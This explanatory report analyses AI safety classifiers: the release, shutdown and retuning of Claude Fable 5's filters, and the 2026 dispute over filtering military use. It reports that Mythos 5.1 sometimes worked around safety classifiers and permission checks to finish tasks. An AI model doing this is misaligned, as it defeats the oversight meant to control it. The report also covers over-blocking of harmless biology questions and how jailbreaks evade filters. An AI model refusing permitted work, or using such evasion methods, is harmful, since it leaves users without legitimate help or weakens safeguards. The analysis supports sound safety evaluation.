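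Suppliers sometimes admit that their filters can be evaded. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents a guardrail platform as the best available at detecting attempts to manipulate a model, but also warns that targeted attacks may still succeed. Young found that filters performed much worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests the same weakness, even though those prompts were fixed in advance.

Some guard models are unstable even when nobody is attacking them. Many business chatbots look up relevant documents and add them to the conversation before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested how this affects guard models. Adding documents changed their verdicts on 10.9% of requests on average, and about 72% of those changes were from a correct verdict to a wrong one. The second most stable model when judging requests was the least stable when judging answers. If the bank's chatbot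 retrieves the bank's product leaflets, testing the filter on questions without them may overstate how well it works in practice.

Third-party suppliers have a harder time fixing weaknesses because they can't retrain the main model. A supplier that doesn't keep customers' prompts may never learn that someone has evaded its filter. If a bank runs a guard model that anyone can download, attackers can practise on their own copy, where the bank can't see them. The bank then has to notice the evasion in its own records and either install a new version of the guard model or train one.

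### Which misusers a higher cost stops

AISI's testers have broken system after system, including ones that had survived thousands of hours of paid attack. This record suggests that filters eventually fail against misuse in which one success is enough and the attacker can be patient. A skilled group seeking one dangerous piece of information for a weapon would hardly be put off by 30 or even 100 hours of work. Repairing the filter afterwards would help little, because the group would already have its answer. Filters on open-weight models can't be relied on either, because operators can remove them.

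Another reading is that a filter doesn't have to be unbeatable, because most people who misuse AI are not experts and won't spend seven hours trying to get past one. This applies well to the bank, since fraud is a business and most scam scripts aren't worth much effort. It also applies to a novice interested in biological weapons. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts did, and OpenAI argues that they would have to come back repeatedly for help with practical problems. Each return is another chance for the filter to catch them and for the company to close the account.

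OpenAI makes a similar argument about hacking, which can take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. If the attacker needed a new jailbreak for each exchange, the attack would soon become impractical. But some of the jailbreaks AISI found in GPT-5.6 kept working through long tasks, including finding security flaws and writing code to exploit them. If attackers can find such jailbreaks, OpenAI's argument depends on how quickly it detects and blocks them.

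Making a filter harder to evade can also give defenders time. AISI calls the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and criminals being able to use it cheaply an "adaptation buffer". During this period, software companies could repair flaws, for example, and governments could prepare for new threats. The buffer may be short for hacking. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. A strong filter on the best closed model may therefore delay criminals' access to a new hacking ability by only a few months, and the delay helps only if defenders use it to prepare.

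Even that delay requires every model that can do the harmful task to be well protected. FAR.AI warns that attackers who fail with one model will try others, so the weakest filter within reach matters most. If only two or three companies have a model that can do something dangerous, it is realistic to expect strong filters on all of them. It is not realistic for scam scripts, because a fraudster blocked by a bank's chatbot can get a script from almost any other chatbot.

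## Claude Fable 5: a public release that depended on classifiers

In June 2026, Anthropic released a model to the public with a filter because it considered the model too dangerous to sell to everyone without one. According to Anthropic's launch post of June 9, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important software, and everyone else got Fable 5, so the filter accounts for almost the whole difference between the two products. Anthropic had restricted an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, since April because it didn't yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release.

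### What the classifiers blocked

The launch post lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. On Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, but nobody in those tests tried to evade them.

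Attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, so Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Attacking a client's network to test it | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
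| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow |

Scams that don't involve malware fall outside these classifiers, so the bank would still need a separate filter for its fraud rule.

The rule for biology and chemistry was much blunter and sent most requests to Opus 4.8, harmless or not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes an exercise that helps explain why. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Six teams are too few to prove much, but Anthropic worried that the model could also replace scarce experts in weapons work.

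Anthropic's own apps fell back to Opus automatically. The API, which other companies use to build on the model, returned a refusal by default, with a code for the reason. A company that wanted its users to get an answer had to turn on fallback or write its own.

Fallback allows a wider safety margin because a wrong flag does less harm. In the bank example, a wrong block cost $5 and a missed scam cost $500, so the best threshold was about 0.01. If a weaker model answers instead and the inconvenience costs only 50 cents, the threshold falls to 0.50 / 500.50, or about 0.001. The filter can then act on requests that look a tenth as suspicious. But this works only if the weaker model can't do the harmful task. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability for these high-risk requests.

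### How often users met a fallback

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions or, equivalently, that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Two other percentages that soon circulated are compatible with this result because they measure different things.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. The index combines ten tests, so its mix of subjects differs from that of ordinary users. Anthropic estimated that a separate safeguard, against helping to develop rival frontier models, would affect 0.03% of traffic, according to the original system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The first version of this safeguard would have made the model's answers less useful without telling the user. Anthropic replaced it with an ordinary,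 visible fallback within 48 hours.

A share of sessions is also larger than a share of requests. Suppose a session contains 20 requests and each has the same independent chance q of setting off a classifier. The share of sessions with at least one fallback is 1 − (1 − q)^20, which equals 5% when q is about 0.26%. So one request in 390 would be enough to produce the launch figure. (The session length is invented, and real flags cluster, because someone who asks one biology question often asks another.)

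How fallbacks cluster by subject matters more than their average rate. If 4% of sessions were about biology and every one of them fell back, Anthropic could still accurately report that over 95% of sessions were unaffected. A biologist would have found the model nearly useless for work, while a lawyer might never have seen a fallback.

### The shutdown

The filter's first public crisis came on June 12, three days after the launch, when the US Department of Commerce issued an export control directive, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

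Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around the safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow, meaning it didn't unlock a wide range of hacking skills. It added that the flaws shown in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also argued that if every company had to recall a product over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would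 stop.

The government's reasons are harder to judge. Anthropic says the letter cited national security but gave no details, so this account of the concern comes from the company that lost its product. There was a reasonable case for caution, because the filter was the main thing keeping Mythos-level hacking skills from the public, and Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Three days after the launch, officials could hardly have known whether one bypass would lead to others.

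But Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic and the government mostly disagreed about how serious a bypass has to be before a government takes a product off the market.

### The terms of return

The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the added limits as a response to the government's concerns. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards,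 prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is recall on one known attack that the classifier was trained on, so it doesn't measure how well the filter would do against a new one. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, and the 5% figure dates from before the change.

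To avoid a repeat, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
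- How easily can attackers find it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", scoring stops and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0, since every model it tested could do the same thing. The rule is a sensible way to rank repairs, but Anthropic is proposing it and would have benefited from it in June.

Under this rule, a jailbreak's rating can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. It would have been severe in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, if rival models catch up with Fable 5, each jailbreak would rate lower, even though attackers as a whole would be better equipped.

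### What over-blocking cost

In its June statement, Anthropic acknowledged many users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them (36%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
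|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

The test is small and has no named author. It used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, and ran them through one program at one point. The 36% also depends mostly on which subjects were chosen. A test with only mathematics would have given 0%, and one with only high-school biology would have given 100%.

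Still, the main result is credible. The tester published the method, and the result matches Anthropic's description of a filter that caught nearly all biology. Fifteen questions are enough to support it, because if the true block rate for such questions were below about 82%, all 15 would be blocked less than 5% of the time. The sample is too small to support the tester's more striking claim that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. If the filter blocked both equally often, a gap of 15 to 11 or larger would still arise about one time in ten.

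Whether these blocks were classifier errors is also debatable. Anthropic had decided to send most biology requests to a weaker model, so the classifier was largely following its rule. A classifier better trained on the same rule would still have blocked the requests about giraffes, and only a narrower rule could have let them through.

A student using the app lost little when a question was blocked, because Opus 4.8 could answer it instead. People who had automated their work lost more. In the outside test, a blocked question returned an error, and the tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job run by several agents. Professional biologists lost the most, because the blocked requests were the ones for which they needed the stronger model. Security testers had a similar problem, since the blocked list included attacking a client's system with permission.

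### The August retuning

On August 7, Anthropic released a retrained biology classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and produced new training data. Users could ask about lab results and symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

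The new classifier may also miss more harmful requests. The 85% figure can't show whether it does, because harmful requests are too rare to change it much. Suppose the old classifier flagged 10,000 requests, of which 50 were real attempts at harm, and the new one flags 1,500. If the new one still catches all 50, fallbacks have fallen by 85%. If it misses 25 of them and is otherwise unchanged, it flags 1,475, and fallbacks have fallen by 85.25%, even though its recall is half the old classifier's.

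Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate for either version. There is reason to think misses rose little, if at all. Retraining can make a classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas raising the old classifier's threshold could only have let more requests through. Anthropic also kept blocking dual-use research, which leaves a buffer between everyday questions and weapons work.

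The remaining danger is that harmful requests can be disguised. Anthropic warns that sophisticated groups make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and the retuning gave these groups more kinds of ordinary request to imitate. To show that the retuned classifiers don't miss more harmful requests than before, Anthropic would need to test both versions on the same labelled set of harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publish the share each version caught.

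### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The evidence for the cybersecurity filter is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, reports both how well the filter caught harmful content and how often it blocked legitimate work. The filter has the same two-stage design as Constitutional Classifiers++. It caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test. It blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's filter had, but still more than the filter on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

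Part of the improvement came from changing the rule so that Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version. A test in which two strong filters block nearly every harmful example is also a poor way to compare them, since it leaves little room for one to do better.

Outside testers found no universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a working attack from it alone, though in four sessions its testers produced one with help from a second, weaker model. An automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. In Anthropic's own test with an automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, so reducing false alarms doesn't seem to have made evasion much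 easier.

The system card also reports that, while monitoring use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers to finish a user's task. All such behaviour, including getting around faulty permission checks, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Still, a filter on an agent may have to prevent the model, as well as the user, from bypassing it.

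Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, describes the same arrangement. The two products share one model, Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

### Fewer blocks for verified users

Verification lets a company consider who is asking, which the text of a request rarely shows. Anthropic now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program and a Cyber Verification Program, which give approved users looser filters in their own field, so an approved biologist doesn't automatically get looser filters for cybersecurity.

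The first objection is delay. At launch, Anthropic said some biology researchers would get access "in the coming weeks". Two months later, it acknowledged Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development. By September, the life sciences programme covered Mythos 5.1, but the cyber programme didn't yet, and Anthropic pointed security professionals to Opus 5 in the meantime. Attackers don't have to wait for approval if they can use another model, so a slow programme can put defenders at a disadvantage.

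During the wait, Anthropic ran Claude Security, its product that scans customers' code for flaws, on Mythos 5.1 and made it available to all its enterprise customers. This quickly gave many defenders the stronger model's help. It also gave Anthropic an advantage over security companies that wanted to build a competing product on the same model.

Checking identity is a second difficulty. The June shutdown was worldwide because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. Approving an organisation is easier than checking each person, but it doesn't establish who is using the account or stop an employee from misusing it. The model isn't a reliable check either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

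From launch, Anthropic required all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be stored for 30 days, including traffic from verified customers and traffic through cloud hosts. It promised not to train models on the data and to log any staff access. The records help it find attacks spread over many requests and identify mistaken flags. But a hospital or law firm may have promised its own clients that nobody else will keep their information. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) treated the release as a matter for boards of directors, and Anthropic acknowledged that the policy caused real problems with customers. When Fable 5.1 came out, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the release's new enterprise safeguards as part of an effort to address customers' concerns.

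### What carries over to third-party filters

A bank that buys a filter can copy some of these practices. It can start with a broad rule and narrow it as it learns which harmless requests get blocked. It can publish what it intends to block, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity, so that users can tell a strict rule from a mistake. If a supplier says an update reduces false alarms, the bank can ask for the filter's recall on the same test before and after the update. The bank may be better placed than Anthropic to verify people, because it already knows its customers and staff.

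Falling back to a weaker model would work less well for the bank. It protected against hacking and weapons work because those tasks need a very capable model. Almost any model can write a scam script, so the bank would have to refuse the request or pass it to a person.

An outside supplier also lacks much of what made the Fable 5 filter strong. It has no probe inside the model, and it may not know what the model can do until customers are already using it. Anthropic, by contrast, could test the technique on its own model when Amazon's report arrived, train a new classifier and deploy it everywhere within three weeks.

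Anthropic and third-party filter vendors also have different commercial incentives. Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5 until it trusted the filter, and after June 12 it also had to satisfy the government, so it had good reason to accept many wrong blocks. A vendor whose filter blocked harmless questions from a bank's customers would probably lose the contract, and its easiest remedy would be to raise the threshold for blocking.

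## Filtering by purpose: the 2026 dispute over military use

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a filter can look for that content. But armed forces mostly want AI for tasks that involve ordinary-looking text, such as sorting intelligence reports, and critics object to the purpose of some of that work. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out over two such purposes, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without a human decision. Part of the dispute was whether a filter could prevent either use.

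### The memo and Palantir's offer

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records on these deals that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* explains that Claude reached classified users through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Palantir was therefore already where a third-party filter would go, between Anthropic and some of the officials using Claude.

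The Pentagon then asked for new terms allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted exceptions for the two purposes it objected to, and the talks broke down on February 27, 2026. The Pentagon said it would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would keep Claude out of defence contracts. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day.

Within hours, Amodei wrote a 1,600-word memo to Anthropic's staff. According to The Decoder, he said Palantir had offered both companies a classifier that would supposedly block certain applications. He thought Palantir saw Anthropic's problem as "some unhappy employees" who needed something that "placates them". OpenAI's deal also included a safety layer, and Amodei judged such approaches to be "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use.

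Those percentages are a rival's guess, written on a bad day, and no test supports them. Six days later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and added that it did not reflect "careful or considered views" and was out of date. Amodei did not specifically withdraw the estimate or the technical reasoning, but the disclaimer covers the whole memo, so the 80% can't be taken as Anthropic's settled view. *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, a post on the blog thezvi, whose writer strongly sympathizes with the company, describes most of the memo as a correct technical explanation.

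The story of Palantir's offer also comes from one side. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told a summit that Palantir was "the anti-surveillance company", according to Fortune (2026), but he was responding to a broader accusation and did not address the classifier. No public description of the classifier's design or accuracy has emerged. A person who knew OpenAI's plans told reporters that the company was not working with Palantir on defence, so the classifier may never have filtered any of OpenAI's military traffic.

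### What the text leaves out

Amodei's technical argument doesn't rely on the percentages. It starts from the fact that both of Anthropic's exceptions depend on circumstances. A weapon is fully autonomous if no person approves the strike. Surveillance is domestic if the data are about people in the United States, and some of the hardest cases depend on how the government got the data.

The model's input need not mention any of these circumstances. A model asked to rank 40 vehicles by how likely each is to be a missile launcher does the same work whether an officer then checks the list or a drone acts on it. A user can also describe the circumstances falsely. Amodei wrote that a jailbreak could be "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". Writing a false sentence about where a spreadsheet came from takes seconds, while experts need hours to get past the best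 filters against biological misuse.

A classifier that reads only text gives identical requests the same score, whatever their purpose. Suppose analysts send 1,000 identical requests to compare two lists of phone locations and name the phones on both. Of these, 980 are permitted because the phones belong to foreign fighters, and 20 are prohibited because the phones belong to Americans who attended a protest. The filter can allow all 1,000 requests and miss the 20, or block all 1,000 and wrongly stop the 980. Blocking half at random would catch about 10 of the 20 and wrongly stop about 490 of the 980. At any setting, recall equals the false-positive rate, and only 2% of the blocked requests are prohibited.

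Blocking everything prevents 20 misses but causes 980 wrong blocks, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a wrong block. Someone who regards mass surveillance as a threat to democracy might accept that ratio, but a commander in the middle of a war probably would not.

Real requests are rarely all identical. Suppose 5 of the 20 prohibited requests contain a giveaway that no permitted request has, such as a list of street addresses in Ohio, and the other 15 look exactly like permitted ones. The filter can catch the 5 without any false alarms. If it also blocks a share f of the requests without a giveaway, its recall is:

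r = 5/20 + (15/20) × f

To catch 17 of the 20, f has to be 0.8, so the filter would wrongly block 784 permitted requests. A better classifier helps only if it detects clues the first one missed.

The importance of the argument therefore depends on how often the contents of a prohibited request show that it is prohibited, which varies among the circumstances. Location is the easiest to detect, because the data may include American phone numbers or coordinates. Amodei's claim that a model doesn't know whether its data come from US citizens is too strong for these cases, though analysts could replace the numbers with codes, and data about an American living abroad may look like data about anyone else. The source of the data is harder to detect, because a file of phone locations that an agency bought from a broker can be identical to one it collected with a warrant. Human approval of a strike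 may be impossible to detect from the request, because it comes after the model has answered.

The Pentagon could supply the missing facts. Its software could label each dataset with its source and hold back any list of targets until an officer had signed it. A filter could then check for the label and the signature. This would catch careless analysts and honest mistakes, but it would do little to stop senior officials who decided to break the rule, because the Pentagon's own staff would write the labels.

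### Rules written around intent and law

A filter also needs a rule to apply. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract that would provide one. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but forbids using them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

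Critics pointed out that the government considers some uses of Americans' data lawful, including the bulk purchase of commercial data. On March 2, OpenAI amended the contract to bar "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. The amendment also records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, even with purchased data. OpenAI added that serving Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would require a new agreement.

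The amendment strengthens the contract but makes filtering harder, because intent is another fact that the filtered text may not show. Nolan notes that US intelligence agencies may already process Americans' data collected "incidentally" while watching someone else. An analyst might run the same search over the same file in a deliberate case and an incidental one.

The word "surveillance" is also a problem because it can be read narrowly. In *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi), Brad Carson, a former Pentagon official, imagines how a hostile government lawyer would read the amendment. The lawyer would argue that surveillance, under the main US law on intelligence surveillance, means acquiring the contents of communications with a device, so analysing location records that the government has bought would not count. The lawyer would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something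 continuous, so a single search might not count either. Carson still considers the amendment an improvement if the Pentagon applies it in good faith.

Whoever trains OpenAI's classifier has to decide which reading to use before labelling any examples. One of Carson's examples is a search for everyone who had a certain make of phone near a certain street in Tulsa on a certain day. A request like that would be labelled prohibited under the reading OpenAI gave the public, but permitted under the hostile lawyer's reading. A classifier trained on the lawyer's reading would let the request through while working as intended.

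The final disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon seems to have been over purchased data. Amodei wrote that, near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". The blogger thezvi gives a similar account, drawing partly on private sources. Both accounts come from people on Anthropic's side of the dispute. If they are accurate, they help explain why Anthropic wouldn't rely on a filter instead of the phrase, since filters are especially bad at detecting how someone obtained a file.

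The rule on weapons depends on policy that the Pentagon writes. Amodei objected that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, could change the policy on human control by himself. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. According to thezvi, almost all legal opinions on this point contradict OpenAI, although the company has a better case on weapons, where the contract cites a Pentagon directive by its date.

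### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI bases its case on more than a classifier. It says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, will offer the models only through the cloud, and will run and update the classifiers itself. It also says engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will stay involved. According to OpenAI, these measures let it independently verify that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

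The cloud-only rule restricts some uses without classifying anything. An autonomous drone has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, so its model generally has to be on board, and OpenAI won't supply models for that. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for weapons elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* notes that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making, though they also make a system easier to cut off. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because such use would have been in the cloud anyway. The rule also doesn't restrict surveillance, which relies on large-scale data analysis, the work cloud computing suits best.

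OpenAI's post does not give the classifiers' categories, thresholds or error rates, and OpenAI may not have been able to provide them yet. Days after the announcement, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy in the US, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The two sides had set aside three months to settle the technical safety mechanisms and other matters. Yet OpenAI had already said it was confident, partly because of its safety stack, that mass surveillance with its models "cannot happen".

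The cleared staff handle the problem of identical text better, because they can ask where a file came from, but they cannot ask about every file. To use invented numbers, if the Pentagon sent 100,000 requests a day and ten engineers each looked into 20, they would cover 0.2% of them. They would need some other way of choosing which requests to look into, and officials who wanted to hide something might not answer truthfully.

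### Signs in the pattern of use

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI who was giving a personal view, argued that a safety stack doesn't need to be perfect to stop mass surveillance, because mass surveillance has to be large. Suppose an agency wants to analyse 300,000 people and puts 100 in each request. It needs 3,000 requests. If reviewers read a random one in every 1,000, the chance that they read at least one of these is:

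1 − (1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 95%

If someone spied on one person with a single request, the chance that a reviewer would read it would be only 0.1%. The reviewer would also have to realize what the request was for. If reviewers recognized the purpose of one in ten of the requests they read, the chance of discovering someone who made many requests would fall to about 26%.

Automated checks could also look at searches in aggregate. Thousands of similar searches covering American cities would be suspicious even if each looked routine. High volume alone would not be suspicious, because lawful foreign intelligence work also involves analysing huge amounts of data.

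Critics replied that they worried less about disguise than about surveillance that might look just like ordinary data analysis. Spotting it by its overall pattern, they said, would be very different from spotting requests about weapons or hacking. Barak agreed that it would take different methods, but thought OpenAI could follow the same general process of measuring the risk and testing safeguards against it. Barak was also glad that OpenAI wasn't serving the intelligence agencies for the time being, since their permitted and prohibited work might be harder to tell apart.

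One of Barak's examples supports Amodei's premise. In it, the leaders of a tax agency staffed by AI agents order audits of their political enemies. An agent that receives one of these orders may be unable to tell why the leaders picked that person. A human auditor who reads the news at home might work it out. Someone who could see the whole list of audits might also work it out, which is Barak's point about scale, but only if that person is independent of the leaders.

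Detecting a pattern also requires a record. The critics assumed that OpenAI would keep no logs of classified use, in which case nobody at the company could compare one week's requests with the next. OpenAI's post on the agreement doesn't specify how long anyone keeps logs. A filter could keep running totals and discard the text. OpenAI later used a similar system for commercial customers who don't allow it to store data, and those customers investigate the alerts themselves. That works well when a company wants to catch a rogue employee, but here the customer would be the Pentagon, and the critics feared that the Pentagon itself would order the surveillance.

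Suppliers have found out about military surveillance in other ways. In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In September, after a review, Microsoft withdrew some storage and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft said the review had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content, which its privacy commitments prohibited.

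The journalists' sources prompted the review, not a filter alert. The case wasn't a fair test of content filters, because it mainly concerned stored recordings rather than requests to a model. But it shows that a cloud host can enforce a rule about purpose once someone tells it what a customer is using its service for.

A supplier that asks about purpose may also offend its customer. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, alleged that Anthropic had been asking whether the military used its models in the operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and that Palantir had told the Pentagon about it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with Palantir, apart from routine technical conversations.

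### Claude Gov

In its post, OpenAI contrasts its approach with that of other AI companies, which it says had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. If OpenAI had Anthropic in mind, thezvi's account contradicts this claim. Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic made for classified networks, reportedly had trained refusals and separate monitoring classifiers, which could block a request or flag it for later analysis. Anthropic also had engineers on hand who could monitor queries.

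Anthropic was therefore using much the same kind of safeguard that Amodei's memo dismissed as mostly theatre. This is awkward for Amodei but not quite a contradiction, since the memo allowed that such measures have some effect. Anthropic's original contract also reportedly banned domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human involved, and Anthropic could reasonably value a filter as a supplement to those terms while rejecting it as a replacement.

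There is little evidence of how well the Claude Gov filter worked. As of early March, thezvi had heard of no complaint that it had refused something it should have allowed, and Anthropic had not objected to any of the military's uses. That record is consistent with a filter that made few mistakes or one that rarely blocked anything.

Anthropic later gave the courts an account that is hard to reconcile with this monitoring. In March, an Anthropic executive named Ramasamy said the company could not see what military users typed. It could update the model only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). In April, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported, the company told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its technology, and no technical ability or "kill switch" to control it, once the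 Pentagon had deployed it.

Both accounts could be true. The classifiers may have run inside the government's network and reported only to cleared staff there, so that Anthropic's offices learned nothing. But each account also suited its source's argument. Anthropic's lawyers were answering the charge that the company had too much control, while thezvi, writing in March, was answering the charge that it had too few safeguards.

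### Who can change the filter

A filter that only the supplier can change protects the public from misuse by the military, but the military may worry that the filter could fail, or that the supplier could tighten it, during an operation. This conflict reached a federal appeals court in Washington, which on September 25, 2026 upheld the government's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Over the summer, a judge in California had ruled that a parallel designation was illegal because it punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon.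 Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review of the September decision.

The majority's fear was about the model's design, but it would apply at least as well to a separate filter, which is much easier to change. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the company updates its classifiers as it sees fit, which should worry the Pentagon for the same reason. Either the Pentagon trusts OpenAI more than it trusted Anthropic, or OpenAI has less discretion than it suggests.

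There is some reason to suspect the second. According to thezvi, both sides in Anthropic's talks believed that once a contract allowed all lawful uses, the supplier could not legally build a safety stack that deliberately refused lawful requests unless the contract made an explicit exception. If they were right, and thezvi warns that they may not have been, OpenAI can choose how its filter works but can't freely choose what it blocks. The March amendment would then matter a great deal, because it gives OpenAI a written basis for blocking surveillance that the government might otherwise call lawful.

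The Pentagon also tried to limit refusals directly. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports on a contract document that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon looked into it.

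Even as a draft, the clause shows that the Pentagon wanted a limit on refusals, which is different from a limit on mistakes. In the example with 20 prohibited requests in every 1,000, a perfect filter refuses 2% of the traffic. If a contract capped refusals at 1%, it would have to let 10 of the 20 through. A supplier could meet the cap by raising the filter's threshold for refusing a request, and nobody outside would see the difference.

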